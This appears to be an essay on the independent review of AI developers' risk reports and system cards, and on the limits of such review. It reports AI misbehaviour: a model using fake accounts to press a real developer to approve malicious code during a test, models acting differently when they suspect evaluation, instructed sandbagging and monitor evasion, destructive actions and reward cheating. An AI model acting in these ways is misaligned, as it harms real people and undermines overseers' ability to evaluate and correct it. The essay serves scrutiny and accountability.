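In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Anthropic had based its argument on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

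METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than alignment training or safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reasons for a low risk rating matter as much as the rating. Safeguards that keep the risk low may also protect against the next model. But if the risk is low because the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the rating becomes less reassuring with each release, since developers are trying to make every model more capable than the last.

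METR had read the internal version of the Risk Report. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, but public readers could see only that something was missing, not whether it would have made them more or less worried.

METR reviewed another part of the report in November, this time with much better access.

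| | Misalignment review, October | Automated research review, November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR could use | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | A private version of the report and extensive other data |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | Could veto or redact it | Could redact non-public information |
| METR's conclusion | Risk low, mainly because of limited capabilities | Risk low, but the models may have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

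In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "low" but disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had already become good enough at AI research to cross a threshold the company had set for itself. METR considered it plausible that they had. A reader who saw only the shared conclusion would miss this disagreement.

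### Who decides what the public sees?

Anthropic did not redact anything in the October review, and its comments did not change any of METR's conclusions, according to METR. METR also described the review as relatively lightweight, because it relied on Anthropic's own document and did not collect new evidence.

Akinai (2026), in a Japanese news article, reported that Anthropic announced broader access for METR on 15 October. Anthropic had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors have, along with company hardware and a place to work. It would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

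Even without a veto, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on the missing evidence, and it included a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside scientists might have read it differently. They still have to trust METR's judgement, though this is an improvement on having to trust Anthropic's.

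In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR doesn't deserve this trust. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

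METR criticised two of Anthropic's Risk Reports within six months, which partly answers the concern that it wants only to please the company. The concern about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish an unfavourable opinion but can't make Anthropic delay a release or continue hosting METR's staff.

### When a model suspects a test

Better access doesn't help much if the model behaves differently under observation. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

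Test results are hard to interpret when a model can suspect that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 scenarios, or 2%, and suspects a test in 960 of them. If suspicion had no effect, the other 40 scenarios should contain about one case of misbehaviour. If they contain 10 instead, the model misbehaves about 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 25% of the time when it doesn't. The card would report 2%, but the 25% is more relevant to a customer whose ordinary work never looks like a test. The 25% would also be a rough estimate, because it is based on only 40 scenarios.

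A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would, so a high rate of suspicion doesn't prove that it is changing its behaviour for the test. To find out, a developer has to measure how behaviour changes with suspicion. In the June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic described experiments that suppress the model's internal signs of suspecting a test, which is a sensible way to measure this.

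In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) says the November card for Mythos 5.2 gave readers less help. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal state and found that awareness of a test seemed to influence a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The 43% and AISI's 96% measure different things, since a model can consider that it is in a test without acting on the thought.

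Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, including using fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

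In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation to examine whether the model attacked only because it thought nobody was real. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that the setting is fake.

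Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Readers can't tell from the scores alone whether the models were better trained, which would be good for customers, or more aware of being evaluated, which would mean the test had stopped working.

Tests of dangerous abilities have a related weakness, because a low score is reassuring only if the model did its best. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without its monitors noticing, and could sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI had instructed the model to do these things, so the results don't show whether it tends to do them on its own. OpenAI also found no evidence of messages hidden in the model's reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor,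 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems, not only OpenAI's, are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Comparing one card with another

Customers often want to know whether a new model is safer than the old one or a competitor's, but system cards are a poor guide to this, partly because the tests keep changing. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable, since its policies, graders and test questions change over time. It has also dropped two prompt injection tests because recent models score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. Such changes are reasonable, but they make long-term trends hard to follow.

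The choice of test questions can also make a new model look better than it is. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark around conversations that earlier models had handled badly. Suppose an old model and a new one are equally good, and each fails a random 10% of requests. If a tester gives the new model 100 requests that the old one failed, it will fail about 10 and score about 90%, while the old model scores zero. Real benchmarks are less extreme, but they are biased in the same direction.

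OpenAI acknowledges this problem for its fixed set of jailbreaks. Attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do worse. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra's good results aren't just memorised defences, but the older models are still at a disadvantage.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. In the June card, Anthropic generally took other developers' scores from their own publications or from public leaderboards, though it ran some tests itself. Scores in neighbouring columns may therefore come from tests run with different software, instructions and amounts of computing time.

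Length makes a system card's claims harder to check. The Fable 5 card has 319 pages, including about 120 on alignment and more than 50 on capabilities, which cover around 50 separate tests. Four pages cover attempts to break the cybersecurity safeguards, which matter greatly for a public release. Specialists need the long sections, but a customer could easily miss those four pages.

A common reporting standard would help. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which they developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It says developers should disclose what a test measures, how they ran it, and how the results affected their decisions, so that outsiders can judge how rigorous the test was. It includes a three-page template for developers to fill in.

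STREAM starts with benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, so it would not have covered the BenchCAD or HealthBench mistakes. A developer could also follow it fully and still replace its tests with every release. To make scores comparable, developers would have to keep some tests fixed or run both the old and new versions for a while. OpenAI did the latter when it updated some of Astra's alignment tests and put the new results in an appendix.

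### Publishing bad news

Despite these faults, developers do publish findings that make them look bad. Anthropic reported in the June card that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that the model's internal activity indicated it recognised these actions as transgressions. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that about half of its training environments for computer use had rewarded cheating or left room for it. OpenAI disclosed Astra's reduced monitorability in its short safety overview.

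The Risk Reports contain even less flattering material. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits Anthropic with voluntarily disclosing alarming facts, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unrestricted and unmonitored. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats another disclosure as the most serious in the August report. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on its contractors' chats until April 2026. A system card that only lists such a classifier among the safeguards would not reveal this gap.

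Outsiders use what developers publish to scrutinize them. The Midas Project based its complaints about OpenAI partly on system cards, and cheema could question Anthropic's treatment of evaluation awareness only because Anthropic had measured it. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers at AI companies also study each other's system cards to learn how rivals handle problems such as monitoring. Sharing such details privately is legally and socially difficult, so companies learn from each other mainly through what they publish.

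A published warning doesn't fix the fault, though. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the break-ins reported that summer partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and said it had described both problems in earlier system cards. Those cards were accurate about the kind of behaviour to expect, but neither Anthropic nor the companies that built and ran the tests had taken enough precautions against it.

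Cotra mainly complains that the cards lack the practical detail another company would need to reproduce a method on its own models and see whether it works. Cotra also finds most companies' claims about losing control of AI too general to verify or disprove. More outside auditors alone would not solve that, because an auditor can confirm that a company did what it described and still not know whether the method makes the model safe.
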